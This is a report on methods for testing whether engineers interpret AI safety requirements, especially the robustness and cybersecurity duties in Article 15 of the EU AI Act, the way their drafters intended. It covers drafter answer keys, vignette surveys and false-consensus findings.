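# Measuring whether engineers interpret AI safety requirements the way their drafters intended

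## What it means for an engineer to read a safety requirement as intended

A safety requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a sentence in a law, technical standard or company policy that sets out what an AI system or its developer must do. Many requirements depend on words like "appropriate", "robust" or "dangerous", which engineers have to convert into tests, thresholds and design decisions. The drafters had some idea of what would satisfy the requirement. Researchers can measure whether engineers share that idea by asking them to judge whether the same set of cases meets the requirement, then comparing their judgments with one another and with the drafters' own.

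Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, adopted in 2024, shows why it is worth asking whether engineers read a safety requirement as intended. The article applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for medical devices, university admissions and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the first paragraph requires these systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires them to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

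The article contains no numbers and the Act does not define robustness, so the developer has to set the threshold. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for hiring tools with the item "To what numerical threshold does the appropriate level of robustness correspond?"

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that were meant to fill in the detail. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, so an engineer preparing for Article 15 today has to work mostly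 from the text of the article itself.

### Two meanings of "robustness"

In machine learning, a robust model is roughly one whose performance stays stable when its inputs change, but researchers use the word in several more specific ways. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) collected definitions and found that in computer vision alone, the word has been used for plain performance on held-out test images, generalisation to new domains, tolerance of corrupted images and resistance to attacks. The literature commonly sorts these meanings into two kinds, both of which engineers call robustness. Natural robustness concerns changes that nobody made to fool the model, as when a hospital's new X-ray machine produces images slightly different from those in the training data. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate manipulation, as when an attacker alters a few pixels, often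 too subtly for a person to notice, and the model gets the image wrong.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares Article 15 of the Act with the machine-learning literature and concludes that the article's robustness requirement covers unintentional causes of failure, while its cybersecurity requirement covers intentional ones. On this reading, the robustness requirement covers what engineers call natural robustness, and what they call adversarial robustness falls under cybersecurity. The wording supports this reading, since paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, lists data poisoning (tampering with training data), model poisoning and adversarial examples, while paragraph 4, on robustness, mentions none of them.

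Other papers interpret the same article differently. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a framework for technical assessment, groups adversarial attacks with data drift and component failure under "technical robustness and safety". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards, and covers non-adversarial robustness in another part. Its writers knew the legal analysis by Nolte and colleagues, which they cite in the footnote just before this description.

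EU law isn't consistent on this point either. Recital 27, in the AI Act's preamble, keeps an older notion of "technical robustness" that includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use. The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act counts unintentional causes of harm as cyber threats, so the AI Act splits a concept that the older law treated as one, as Nolte and colleagues point out. According to Tamponi and colleagues, ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard on AI quality, lists adversarial data among the threats relevant to robustness. The draft European cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, which went out for comment in May 2026, instead follows Article 15 and covers poisoning and adversarial examples.

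Even if a system withstands an attack, it matters whether the team classes that attack under robustness or cybersecurity, because Article 15 asks for different amounts of effort for each. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires as much resilience "as possible", whereas paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The classification also affects what counts as evidence. Tamponi and colleagues describe a study of a kidney-cancer classifier whose robustness testing consisted of six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. On Nolte and colleagues' reading of Article 15, those results would be evidence about cybersecurity and provide almost none about whether the classifier meets the robustness requirement.

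### Who reads the text, and which texts they share

In this report, the drafter is the legislature, standards committee or company that writes the requirement. The engineer builds and tests the system. The assessor, who may be an internal reviewer, an outside auditor or a regulator, judges whether the system or its developer has met the requirement. The legal text seldom uses the word "engineer". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) places the ordinary programmer within the "provider", which is the 144-page Act's word for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name.

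Laws are the most general of the texts, and technical standards are supposed to narrow them. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the system complies with the matching part of the Act. But standards can still leave room for judgement. The draft from CEN-CENELEC offers "objective criteria" for judging security measures, yet it also aims at "an appropriate level of cybersecurity" and lets developers substitute other measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided they justify the choice in the technical documentation, the written account of the system that shows compliance. Guidance on robustness will take longer to arrive from the European standards bodies. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards institute, lists a separate European robustness standard on which work began only on 4 August 2026. Meanwhile AESIA,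 Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has issued its own robustness guideline for use until the standards arrive. An engineer in Spain may therefore learn what "robust" means from an assessor before the drafters explain it further.

Safety frameworks are the third kind of text. In these published policies, developers of the most capable models state which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do about them. The drafter, the engineer and the first assessor may all work for the same company, which ought to make misreadings easier to catch. EU rules also apply to these documents, through a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a single commitment in the code using the customary legal methods, which look at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and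 related law, and the purpose of the provision. Those methods produce a defensible legal reading, but it may differ from what the drafters had in mind. The same caution applies to the analysis by Nolte and colleagues, who interpreted the published text.

### Why drafters choose vague words

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards (not to be confused with technical standards). A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the drafter has already decided what speed is allowed and the driver only has to check the speedometer. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, which leaves the driver and, after an accident, a judge to decide what is reasonable.

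AI requirements mix rules with items that need judgement. The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, divides the checks for the article into yes-or-no items and items that need a contextual assessment. Checking that a developer has completed and recorded robustness test reports is a yes-or-no item, but deciding whether the testing "is thorough and covers all relevant scenarios" takes judgement. Even the first item takes some judgement, because the reports must cover "difficult or imperfect conditions" and somebody has to decide which conditions those are.

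*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why drafters leave so much open. The first is that legislators who prefer different meanings can all vote for a text that allows each of them. The second is that nobody can foresee every case, and a broad phrase can cover new ones. Hermanns and colleagues likewise say that many requirements in the AI Act are "intentionally broad", either to fit a variety of cases or to let standards bodies narrow them.

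The second reason is a strong one for robustness. Tamponi and colleagues describe both the kidney-cancer classifier and a system that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Both use the same broad type of neural network on medical images. The tuberculosis researchers trained their system on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, without any attacks. A single numerical threshold in the law would have suited at most one of the two systems.

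The political reason makes measurement harder. If a phrase passed because legislators understood it differently, there may be no single intended meaning for engineers to match. The drafters can then supply at most a set of cases on which they agree, and obtaining that set is itself a problem. Some disagreement among engineers would also be harmless then, since the drafters left the matter open on purpose.

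He et al. use "ambiguity" for every kind of unclear wording, but it is useful to separate ambiguity from vagueness. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, and ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. In the instruction "minimize harm", which they discuss, "harm" is ambiguous because it might mean physical injury only or might include damage to feelings and reputation. The instruction is also vague about how small a harm has to be before it counts as minimal. In Article 15's phrase "appropriate level of robustness", "appropriate" is vague, and "robustness" is ambiguous between the engineer's sense and the Act's. In a test, an ambiguous word should split readers into groups that each answer consistently from case to case, while a vague word should produce scattered answers near the borderline and agreement far from it.

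Readers do not always notice that a word is ambiguous. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), an engineering perspective on an early draft of the Act, praises the wording of Article 15 as "closer to the expectations of those that build these systems". Engineers may be least likely to look up the meaning of wording that sounds familiar to them.

### Agreement and match with intent

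Agreement is how often different readers give the same verdict on the same case, and match with intent is how often they give the verdict the drafters would have given. Readers can agree with one another on every case and still differ from the drafters on all of them.

Suppose ten engineers read a vignette, a short written case, in which an outsider has altered a few pixels in an X-ray and a hospital's classifier has missed a tumour. They are asked whether the failure falls under the robustness requirement in paragraph 4. Nine say yes, because in their field an adversarial example is the textbook robustness problem, and one says no. Suppose the drafters would also say no, because they wrote paragraph 5 to cover this kind of failure.

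Suppose ten engineers apply a requirement to the same case, and nine answer yes and one answers no. They form 45 pairs, and both members give the same answer in 36 of them, so agreement is 80%. If the drafters would have answered no, match with intent is 10%. If the drafters would have answered yes, match with intent is 90%, but agreement is still 80% because the engineers' answers have not changed. We can't tell from those answers which situation is real, so a test of match with intent needs an answer key containing the drafters' recorded verdicts on the test cases.

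Engineers who agree less with each other can even match the drafters more often. If the ten had split five against five, only 20 of the 45 pairs would agree, or 44%, but half the engineers would be right. Agreement is still worth measuring when no answer key exists, because the share of readers who match the drafters on any one case cannot exceed the share who gave the most common answer. Although high agreement proves very little, low agreement proves that some readers missed the intended meaning, if there was one.

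The panel of nine is also plausible. People who trained in the same field learned the same vocabulary, so they will tend to misread a requirement in the same way. An assessor with a machine-learning background would probably side with the nine, and no one would raise the mistake in review. How often this happens is unknown, because no published study appears to have compared engineers' readings of an AI safety requirement with verdicts that its drafters recorded beforehand.

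### Disagreement about words and disagreement about facts

Two engineers can also reach different verdicts even when they read the requirement the same way. Both might take "appropriate" robustness for the tuberculosis system to mean that its performance must not fall by more than five percentage points at a new hospital. One has seen results from a single American hospital and says the system passes. The other suspects that those images were unusually clean and says it fails. Because they disagree about the system, more testing could settle the matter, but rewriting the requirement would not help.

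The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to generate their outputs. Hermanns and colleagues discuss a program that decides asylum applications by applying rules that people wrote. Two engineers could read every line of its code, agree on everything it does, and still dispute whether it "infers" in the relevant sense, and no further test of the program can resolve that dispute. Hermanns and colleagues think it does not infer and so falls outside the Act, but they concede that on a broad reading of the preamble almost every program ever written would qualify.

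The two kinds of disagreement are hard to separate in practice, because the wording of a requirement determines which facts matter. Article 15 applies to whole AI systems, while machine-learning research, as Nolte and colleagues observe, mostly studies models, which are only one component of a system. If an engineer reports excellent results for the model and an auditor asks about the system around it, they may seem to disagree about the evidence when they have read the requirement differently. A written vignette that fixes all the relevant facts helps separate the two, because any remaining disagreement between careful readers should come from the wording.

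The drafters first record their verdicts on a set of cases, before anyone else sees them. Engineers then judge the same cases or build to the same requirement. Researchers measure how far the engineers agree with one another and with the drafters' intent, and they compare auditors and developers' own policies in a similar way. Where readings differ, the drafters look for the cause and rewrite the text. Any remaining disagreement limits how far anyone can enforce the requirement.

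## Recording what the drafters meant

An answer key has to record what the drafters thought the requirement meant when they wrote it, and their later memory of that is unreliable. Once the text is public, they hear from companies, lawyers and journalists, and some drafters acquire reasons to prefer one reading. The best time to ask them is after they have agreed on the wording and before anyone outside has seen it.

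### Building the key

If ten people wrote a requirement, each of them judges the same twenty vignettes alone before the group discusses any of them. In a meeting, the chair or the most senior lawyer tends to speak first and the others follow, so ten matching votes in a show of hands can reflect one person's opinion.

For each vignette, a drafter picks one of three answers: the case meets the requirement, does not meet it, or the text deliberately leaves the decision to whoever applies it. The drafter also writes a sentence explaining why. Without the third answer, a drafter who meant to leave it open would have to guess, and the guess could be mistaken for an opinion.

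The researchers then mark each case as settled if nearly all the drafters gave the same yes or no, open if nearly all said the text leaves the matter to the reader, and split otherwise. They should decide what "nearly all" means before they see any answers, and nine out of ten is a reasonable choice. If ten drafters tossed coins between yes and no, they would agree 9–1 or 10–0 only about 2% of the time, but 8–2 or better about 11% of the time. With twenty cases, the looser threshold would produce about two "settled" cases by luck alone. Chance agreement is a bigger problem in small groups, since three drafters tossing coins would all agree one time in four. For a company policy with three authors, the written reasons may be more informative than the count.

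The drafters confer only after they have given their separate verdicts. Some splits disappear because a drafter had overlooked a fact in the vignette. Others are real disagreements, and the drafters can still reword the requirement. Researchers should keep the verdicts from before and after the discussion, because engineers will see only the requirement and can't tell what the drafters decided if they resolved a split without changing the wording.

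Split cases and open cases both lack a yes-or-no verdict, but on an open case the drafters agree that they meant to leave the decision to engineers. Engineers should therefore get the same three answers to choose from: yes, no, and left open. On an open case, an engineer who says that the text leaves the matter open has matched the drafters, while one who says that the requirement dictates a "no" has misread it. Engineers who recognize that a case is open may still decide it differently, as the drafters intended.

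That freedom makes things harder for the people who have to use it. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. It found that companies generally support the AI Act's risk-based approach but struggle to apply it, particularly when deciding whether a system is high-risk.

Existing studies judge whether a reading is correct by other people's verdicts. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) asked 78 employees of a large industrial company to classify AI systems under the Act with a web tool that led them through a series of questions. The researchers derived the questions from the published law, and two legal experts checked them. The study examined what expertise people needed, where they got stuck and what help they wanted, but it could not show whether anyone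 had understood the Act as its drafters did.

### Recitals and legislative records

Where no answer key exists, researchers have to reconstruct the intended meaning from documents. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, are the best timed of these because the legislature adopts them together with the articles. Recital 12 of the AI Act calls for a definition of an AI system that is clear but still provides "the flexibility to accommodate the rapid technological developments in this field". This is good evidence that the legislators left some room in the definition on purpose, but it doesn't show which systems they left room for. The recital also separates AI from "simpler traditional software systems", but that phrase is about as vague as "AI system".

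Legislative records include drafts, amendments, committee reports and debates. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. According to the European Parliament's timeline, Parliament and the Council of member governments then made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose models. A researcher can compare versions to establish that legislators considered a particular wording and dropped it. The records contain much less about cases that nobody raised. A speech gives the view of one member, who may have been speaking with future judges in mind. Considerable controversy remains over the proper use of such records, as He et al. point out, even in legal systems that produce a lot of them.

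The principles that companies write for their models often come with no such record. When He and colleagues looked at Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic in which a model critiques and revises its answers according to written principles, they found nothing comparable to a legislative history. In one public exercise to draft such principles, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The votes show which statements people liked, but not how they interpreted them. Two people could both have voted for a principle favouring the "most acceptable" response while disagreeing about which response that was.

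Drafters can also explain their wording later, as OpenAI has done with one of its policies. A later explanation shows which reading the drafter is now willing to defend, but outsiders can't tell whether the drafter originally intended that reading.

### Technical standards

A technical standard can turn a word like "robust" into tests and measurements, which makes it more useful to an engineer than a recital. But a committee of experts writes the standard, usually after the law has passed, so it shows how those experts defined the word rather than what the legislators meant by it.

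According to DIN, the European robustness standard is Part 5 of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework", and accuracy is a separate Part 4. Work on the robustness standard began only in August. Part 2 was previously titled "Accuracy and robustness", and DIN's record still has that title, although the abstract describes a standard on transparency. A July list from the Luxembourg government, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), gives Part 2 the title "Transparency" and has no robustness part. The robustness guideline from AESIA, the Spanish regulator, still names Part 2 as the future "foundational standard" for accuracy and robustness, so an engineer who follows the reference will now find a document about transparency.

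Luxembourg's July list showed the only existing harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, as published. Developers who follow a standard are legally presumed to comply only once its reference is in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission announced this step for EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

Because work on Part 5 is so recent, its drafters could still build an answer key. One obstacle is confidentiality, which is required in all ongoing standardisation projects, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee could record its verdicts privately and release them with the finished standard. Time is another obstacle, since CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, have already taken an "exceptional and temporary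 measure" to speed up their AI standards. On 27 November 2026, however, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness about how these standards are developed, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Official guidelines and "limited capacity"

Official guidelines most resemble an answer key, because they often describe cases and give verdicts on them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, contain examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. On its web page, the Commission still presents the guidelines as a draft and warns that the examples are not exhaustive and may change. The examples help a developer decide whether Article 15 applies, but not how much robustness it requires.

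The Commission has finished its guidelines on an earlier question, whether a piece of software is an AI system at all. It approved a draft on 6 February 2025 and issued the formal version on 29 July. The Act's test is whether a system infers, but paragraph 41 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) adds that some systems that infer "in a narrow manner" may still fall outside the definition because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their ...". The guidelines don't define limited capacity or suggest a way to measure it. On 7 February 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published a response to the draft, *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

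Suppose a bank fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for estimating a probability, to 50,000 past loans and uses it to score new applicants. Article 15 applies only to AI systems, so the bank will probably have to meet it if the formula counts as one.

The guidelines support both answers. They count supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, as an AI technique, and give fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example. The loan scorer learns the same way. But paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It says that such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that many years of use may be a sign of this.

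The scope of that exclusion is unclear. It might cover every logistic regression, or only systems meant to speed up some other calculation, which the loan scorer does not do. Paragraph 46 describes basic data processing as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, which hardly fits a formula that got its weights from 50,000 loans. Even if readers agreed on the exclusion's scope, they could still disagree about whether the formula's capacity is "limited".

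The Commission is clearer about a chess program that searches through possible moves using fixed rules. It gives the program in paragraph 48 as an example of methods outside the definition, although paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI. A researcher could record the program's exclusion in an answer key as the Commission's official answer, but has no way to tell whether the officials meant to exclude the loan scorer, never thought about it or disagreed among themselves.

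Even the clear verdicts are limited evidence of what the drafters meant. The Commission proposed the Act, but Parliament and the Council adopted it, and the Commission wrote the guidelines afterwards, taking account of a public consultation and the views of the European AI Board. The guidelines give one collective answer per case and don't record how many officials would have given it on their own. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans to update the guidelines as new questions come up, so an answer key built from them would need a date.

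The choice of answer key can determine whether an engineer's answer counts as correct. One question in Schnitzer and colleagues' tool is whether a system infers its responses "rather than following only fixed rules". An engineer assessing the loan scorer would probably answer yes, but a researcher who reads paragraph 42 broadly would mark that answer wrong.

### Scoring a case on which the drafters split

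Suppose ten officials who worked on the phrase "limited capacity" each judged the loan scorer separately, and six put it outside the definition and four inside. Only 47% of the possible pairs of officials would agree, barely above the 44% for an even split. If researchers treated the majority verdict as correct, they would mark four of the phrase's own drafters wrong. Researchers should report the 6–4 split and count neither answer as an error.

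The case still provides information. Suppose nine of ten engineers put the loan scorer inside the definition. The report on this case would show that 90% of engineers and 40% of drafters put it inside. A randomly chosen engineer and a randomly chosen drafter would agree 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), which is not far below the 47% for two drafters, so it would be unfair to say the engineers got the case wrong. But they seem much surer of the answer than the drafters, and the drafters would want to know that before publishing.

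Leaving split cases out of the score can change it a lot. With a key of twelve settled cases, five split and three open, an engineer who matches the drafters on ten of the settled cases scores 83%. If the researchers also counted the majority verdict on the split cases, and the engineer agreed with it on only one of the five, the score would fall to 65% (11 out of 17). The engineer would lose those points because the drafters disagreed with one another. The published results should therefore include the number of split cases, as a measure of how well the drafters understood their own text.

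### Whether a legislature has an intention to record

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that Congress is a "they", not an "it". Its members vote for different reasons, and the winning option can depend on the order of the votes.

Majority voting can cause a similar problem in an answer key. Suppose three drafters define an AI system differently. Drafter A counts anything that learns from data. Drafter B counts any AI technique that makes a choice or recommendation. Drafter C counts anything too complicated for a person to work through by hand. They judge the loan scorer, the chess program and a learned model that only speeds up a weather simulation.

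| Case | Drafter A | Drafter B | Drafter C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scorer | AI | AI | Not AI | AI |
| Chess program | Not AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Weather model | AI | Not AI | AI | AI |

A majority of the drafters calls each of the three systems AI, but no single drafter calls all three AI. An answer key based on majority votes would therefore attribute to the group a meaning that none of them intended.

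A strict threshold prevents this, because all three cases are 2–1 splits and the key would record no verdict for any of them. The same three drafters would still agree that a spam filter trained on thousands of emails is an AI system and that a database query listing last month's customers is not. Shepsle's argument is a good reason to look for intent one case at a time, but it doesn't show that intent is missing everywhere. Recording the drafters' verdicts is a way to find out where it is missing.

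The objection remains stronger for laws than for other texts. Hundreds of people voted on the AI Act, and most of them probably never thought about logistic regression. Researchers could realistically question only the negotiators and officials who worked on the wording, and their verdicts are not the legislature's. The problem is much smaller for a standards working group or a company policy with a handful of authors. But drafters who agree on a verdict may still have different reasons for it, as with the spam filter, so researchers should not extend the key to cases the drafters never judged.

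### Whether the drafters' intention should count

Textualists hold that a law means what its words would convey to a reasonable reader, whatever its drafters privately intended. The legislature enacted the words, and they are all that the people bound by the law could read. Holding an engineer to an unpublished answer key would likewise mean enforcing a rule the engineer could not read.

EU lawyers rely less on the bare text than American textualists do, but their usual methods don't involve polling the drafters either. The European Commission's study of its code of practice supplements those methods with general principles such as *effet utile*, the idea that readers should give a provision a meaning with some practical effect.

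If textualists are right, a mismatch between how engineers and drafters read a requirement may be the drafters' mistake. When nine of ten engineers say that "robustness" covers an attack on an X-ray classifier, their answers are some evidence of what the word means to the people who have to apply it. A textualist could still side with the drafters, but only with support from the text, such as the separate paragraph on cybersecurity.

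Researchers can avoid the dispute by scoring engineers against the people who will decide real cases. Staff at a supervisory agency would judge the vignettes separately, and researchers would mark each case as settled, split or open, as they would with drafters. An engineer preparing for an inspection may care more about this score than about the drafters' intentions.

However, a key based on the regulator's views measures how well engineers can predict enforcement, and a low score could mean that the regulator misread the law. The key also goes out of date when the agency changes its guidance or a court overrules it, and agencies in different member states may produce different keys for the same product. Courts are even harder to use, because judges rule on the disputes that reach them and will not fill in a questionnaire beforehand. A key based on judges' views has to come from past judgments,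 which do not yet exist for a new law.

The textualist objection is about what should bind an engineer after a law takes effect, so drafters can still use their own key to test a draft before then. Textualists have a particularly strong reason to want that test. On their theory, if most engineers read a draft differently from the people who wrote it, the legislature may be about to enact something its drafters did not mean.

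## Asking engineers to judge short test cases

Once the drafters have recorded their verdicts, the cheapest way to get engineers' verdicts on the same vignettes is a survey, usually called a vignette study.

### Choosing the facts

A study should test one requirement at a time. If an engineer rejects a system under Article 15 as a whole, researchers can't tell from the verdict alone whether the engineer objected to its accuracy, its robustness or its cybersecurity.

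The researchers then list the facts that might change a verdict. For "an appropriate level of robustness", the list could include how far performance falls, what causes the fall, how much harm the errors cause, whether a person checks the output, and whether a better technique was available at a reasonable cost. Real incidents are a good source of such facts. *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, a review of vignette research in health care, recommends basing cases on real data, expert knowledge and existing guidelines, because people decide better when the situation is realistic.

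Each vignette should differ by a single fact from the one it is compared with. If one system has a larger fall in performance and lacks a human check, either difference could explain a change in the verdicts. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since six facts with two possible values each would require 64 vignettes. Starting from one case and changing one fact at a time takes only seven. This shorter design can miss facts that matter only in combination. For example, with a human check in place, engineers might excuse a small fall in performance but not a large one.

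### Four vignettes on "appropriate robustness"

The first vignette is the starting case:

> A company sells software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. On images from the hospital that supplied its training data, the software detects 95 of every 100 cases. Before release, the company tested it on images from a hospital whose machine makes slightly darker pictures, and it detected 70 of every 100. In all the other tests, on images from other machines and on images that testers had altered, it detected close to 95 of every 100. The software's instructions report every result. A doctor examines only the images that the software flags.

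The other three each replace one piece of that text.

| Vignette | Fact changed | New text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Size of the fall | "...and it detected 94 of every 100." |
| 3 | Cause of the fall | "...on images that a tester had darkened slightly to make it fail, and it detected 70 of every 100." |
| 4 | Human check | "A doctor examines every image, whether or not the software flags it." |

After reading Article 15, the engineer judges only whether the software achieves an appropriate level of robustness. The engineer chooses from the same three answers as the drafters: "yes", "no" or "left open".

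Most readers will probably answer no to Vignette 1, because the software misses 30 of every 100 patients at the second hospital and no doctor sees their images. Each of the other vignettes gives readers a possible reason to switch to yes. If everyone had already answered yes to Vignette 1, an improvement could not have changed any answers.

Vignette 2 should be a clear pass. Vignette 3 tests the ambiguity of "robustness". An engineer who thinks the word covers deliberate manipulation should answer no again, while one who puts manipulation under cybersecurity, as Nolte and colleagues do, should answer yes. The second engineer needs the sentence about other tests, because the vignette otherwise gives no evidence about robustness in the narrower sense. Vignette 4 tests whether people take "appropriate" to depend on the safeguards around the software. If the drafters pass it and most engineers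 fail it, the engineers may be judging the model alone when the drafters meant the model together with its safeguards.

Researchers can add versions in which the software detects 80, 85 or 90 cases, to find the point where readers start to disagree about whether the drop is acceptable.

### Assigning the cases and collecting answers

An engineer who judged all four vignettes would notice which fact had changed and might assume it was meant to matter. Giving each engineer one of the four at random and comparing the groups is safer, but the study then needs four times as many engineers to get the same number of verdicts. Researchers can partly make up for this by writing similar sets about other products, such as a hiring tool and a credit scorer, and giving each engineer one vignette from each set in random order. The analysis then has to account for several answers coming from the same person.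 The health-care review cites five different examples of each fact as the usual minimum for a study of how individuals weigh it.

After giving a verdict, the engineer rates their confidence in it and explains it in a sentence. The explanation helps to show whether engineers disagree about the requirement's wording or about the facts of the case. An engineer who writes "30 missed patients is too many" has applied the requirement to the case as written. One who writes "a hospital would notice and recalibrate the machine" has added a fact, so their verdict is weak evidence of how they interpret "appropriate".

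A small trial run will show which facts readers feel they have to invent. If the researchers change a test case as a result, the drafters must judge the new version too.

### Whom to recruit and what they may consult

The main group should be engineers who will apply the requirement to products like those in the vignettes, because an engineer who builds medical software may have learned a different meaning of "robust" from one who builds chatbots. Volunteers are also likely to know more about the law than their colleagues, so researchers should ask how familiar each person is with it and recruit whole teams where they can.

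Lawyers are a useful second group to test. If lawyers match the drafters' verdicts and engineers don't, the text may depend on legal conventions that engineers never learned. If both groups disagree with the drafters, more legal training for engineers is unlikely to help. The drafters' verdicts serve as the answer key, so the drafters should judge vignettes worded exactly as they are for the other groups.

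Participants should be able to consult whatever they would have at work, including the full article, its definitions, the recitals and any official guidelines. Otherwise the study partly tests memory. Schnitzer and colleagues built a web tool for classifying systems under the AI Act, and logs from 67 users showed that they opened definitions and worked examples most often. Only about 9% clicked to see an expert's contact details, although users rated that help very highly in the questionnaire afterwards. Researchers can test whether a set of guidelines helps by giving it to a random half of the engineers.

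Engineers normally talk to colleagues or ask a chatbot at work, but if five of them consult the same chatbot, they may all repeat its interpretation and appear to agree independently. Researchers could forbid both kinds of help in the main study and allow them in a separate group.

### From vehicles in the park to software requirements

This method comes from experimental studies of legal language. In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the rule plainly covered an ordinary car, even if people might argue about roller skates. Fuller asked about a working Second World War truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. He thought nobody could decide whether the ban applied to the truck without considering what the ban was for.

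For decades, philosophers used their own intuitions to debate what a "no vehicles in the park" sign prohibits, and researchers later began asking other people. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* describes an experiment in which participants compared pairs of possible vehicles. Some chose the better example of a vehicle, others the worse violation of the sign, and others the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the wording of the rule and the intention behind it influenced judgements about violations.

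The same distinction affects how a robustness study should phrase its question. Engineers may answer "Is this software robust?" differently from "Does it achieve the level of robustness that Article 15 requires?", because the first question is about a word and the second is about a rule with a purpose. The second is the question they have to answer at work.

Other researchers have used invented cases to test general principles of interpretation. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse recruited 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students to find out which of the courts' traditional rules for reading statutes match ordinary understanding. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, proposed that courts settle contract disputes by surveying the public and adopting the majority's reading. Such a survey measures only agreement, because the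 majority's reading is correct by definition.

The study closest to an engineer's daily work, *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021), surveyed 104 people who work with software requirements about 12 conditional sentences of the form "If A and B then C". Participants disagreed about whether the condition was only sufficient for the result or also necessary. For example, given the requirement "If an image is unusually dark, the software alerts a doctor", some readers would conclude that the software must not send alerts about other images, while others would think the sentence doesn't forbid them. The disagreement persisted even when participants knew how the system behaved. Drafters who replace every vague adjective with a number could therefore still be misunderstood if their requirements contain conditionals.

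### People overestimate how many others share their reading

Drafters may miss such problems when they reread their own text. Psychologists have found that people tend to think their own view is more common than it is, an effect known as false consensus bias.

*False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) tested whether people overestimate how many others share their reading of a contract. The study used two insurance terms that had divided American courts. In one scenario, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and participants had to decide whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the other, blasting for a new ski lodge shook a nearby house, and they had to decide whether "earth movement" had damaged it. The researchers gave one scenario to each of 120 people queuing at a park concession stand. They asked each person for a decision,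 an estimate of how many people out of 100 would agree, and a confidence rating. They later put nearly the same questions to 64 state and federal judges.

| Group and term | Verdict | Share who gave it | Average share they expected to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, "pollution" | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| Public, "pollution" | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Public, "earth movement" | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
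| Public, "earth movement" | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges, "pollution" | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| Judges, "pollution" | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges, "earth movement" | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
| Judges, "earth movement" | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The remaining participants could not decide. For judges, the last column gives the agreement they expected from other judges. Members of the public on both sides typically believed that they were in the majority, although neither side was. The four judges who judged the sand case to be pollution expected about as much agreement as the twenty who didn't. Most participants were moderately or very confident in their verdicts, so confidence was a poor indicator of how contested a case was.

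Dislike of insurance companies doesn't explain the result. For half the members of the public, a "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer did not. In the pollution scenario, 14 of 30 said yes in the first version and 13 of 30 in the second.

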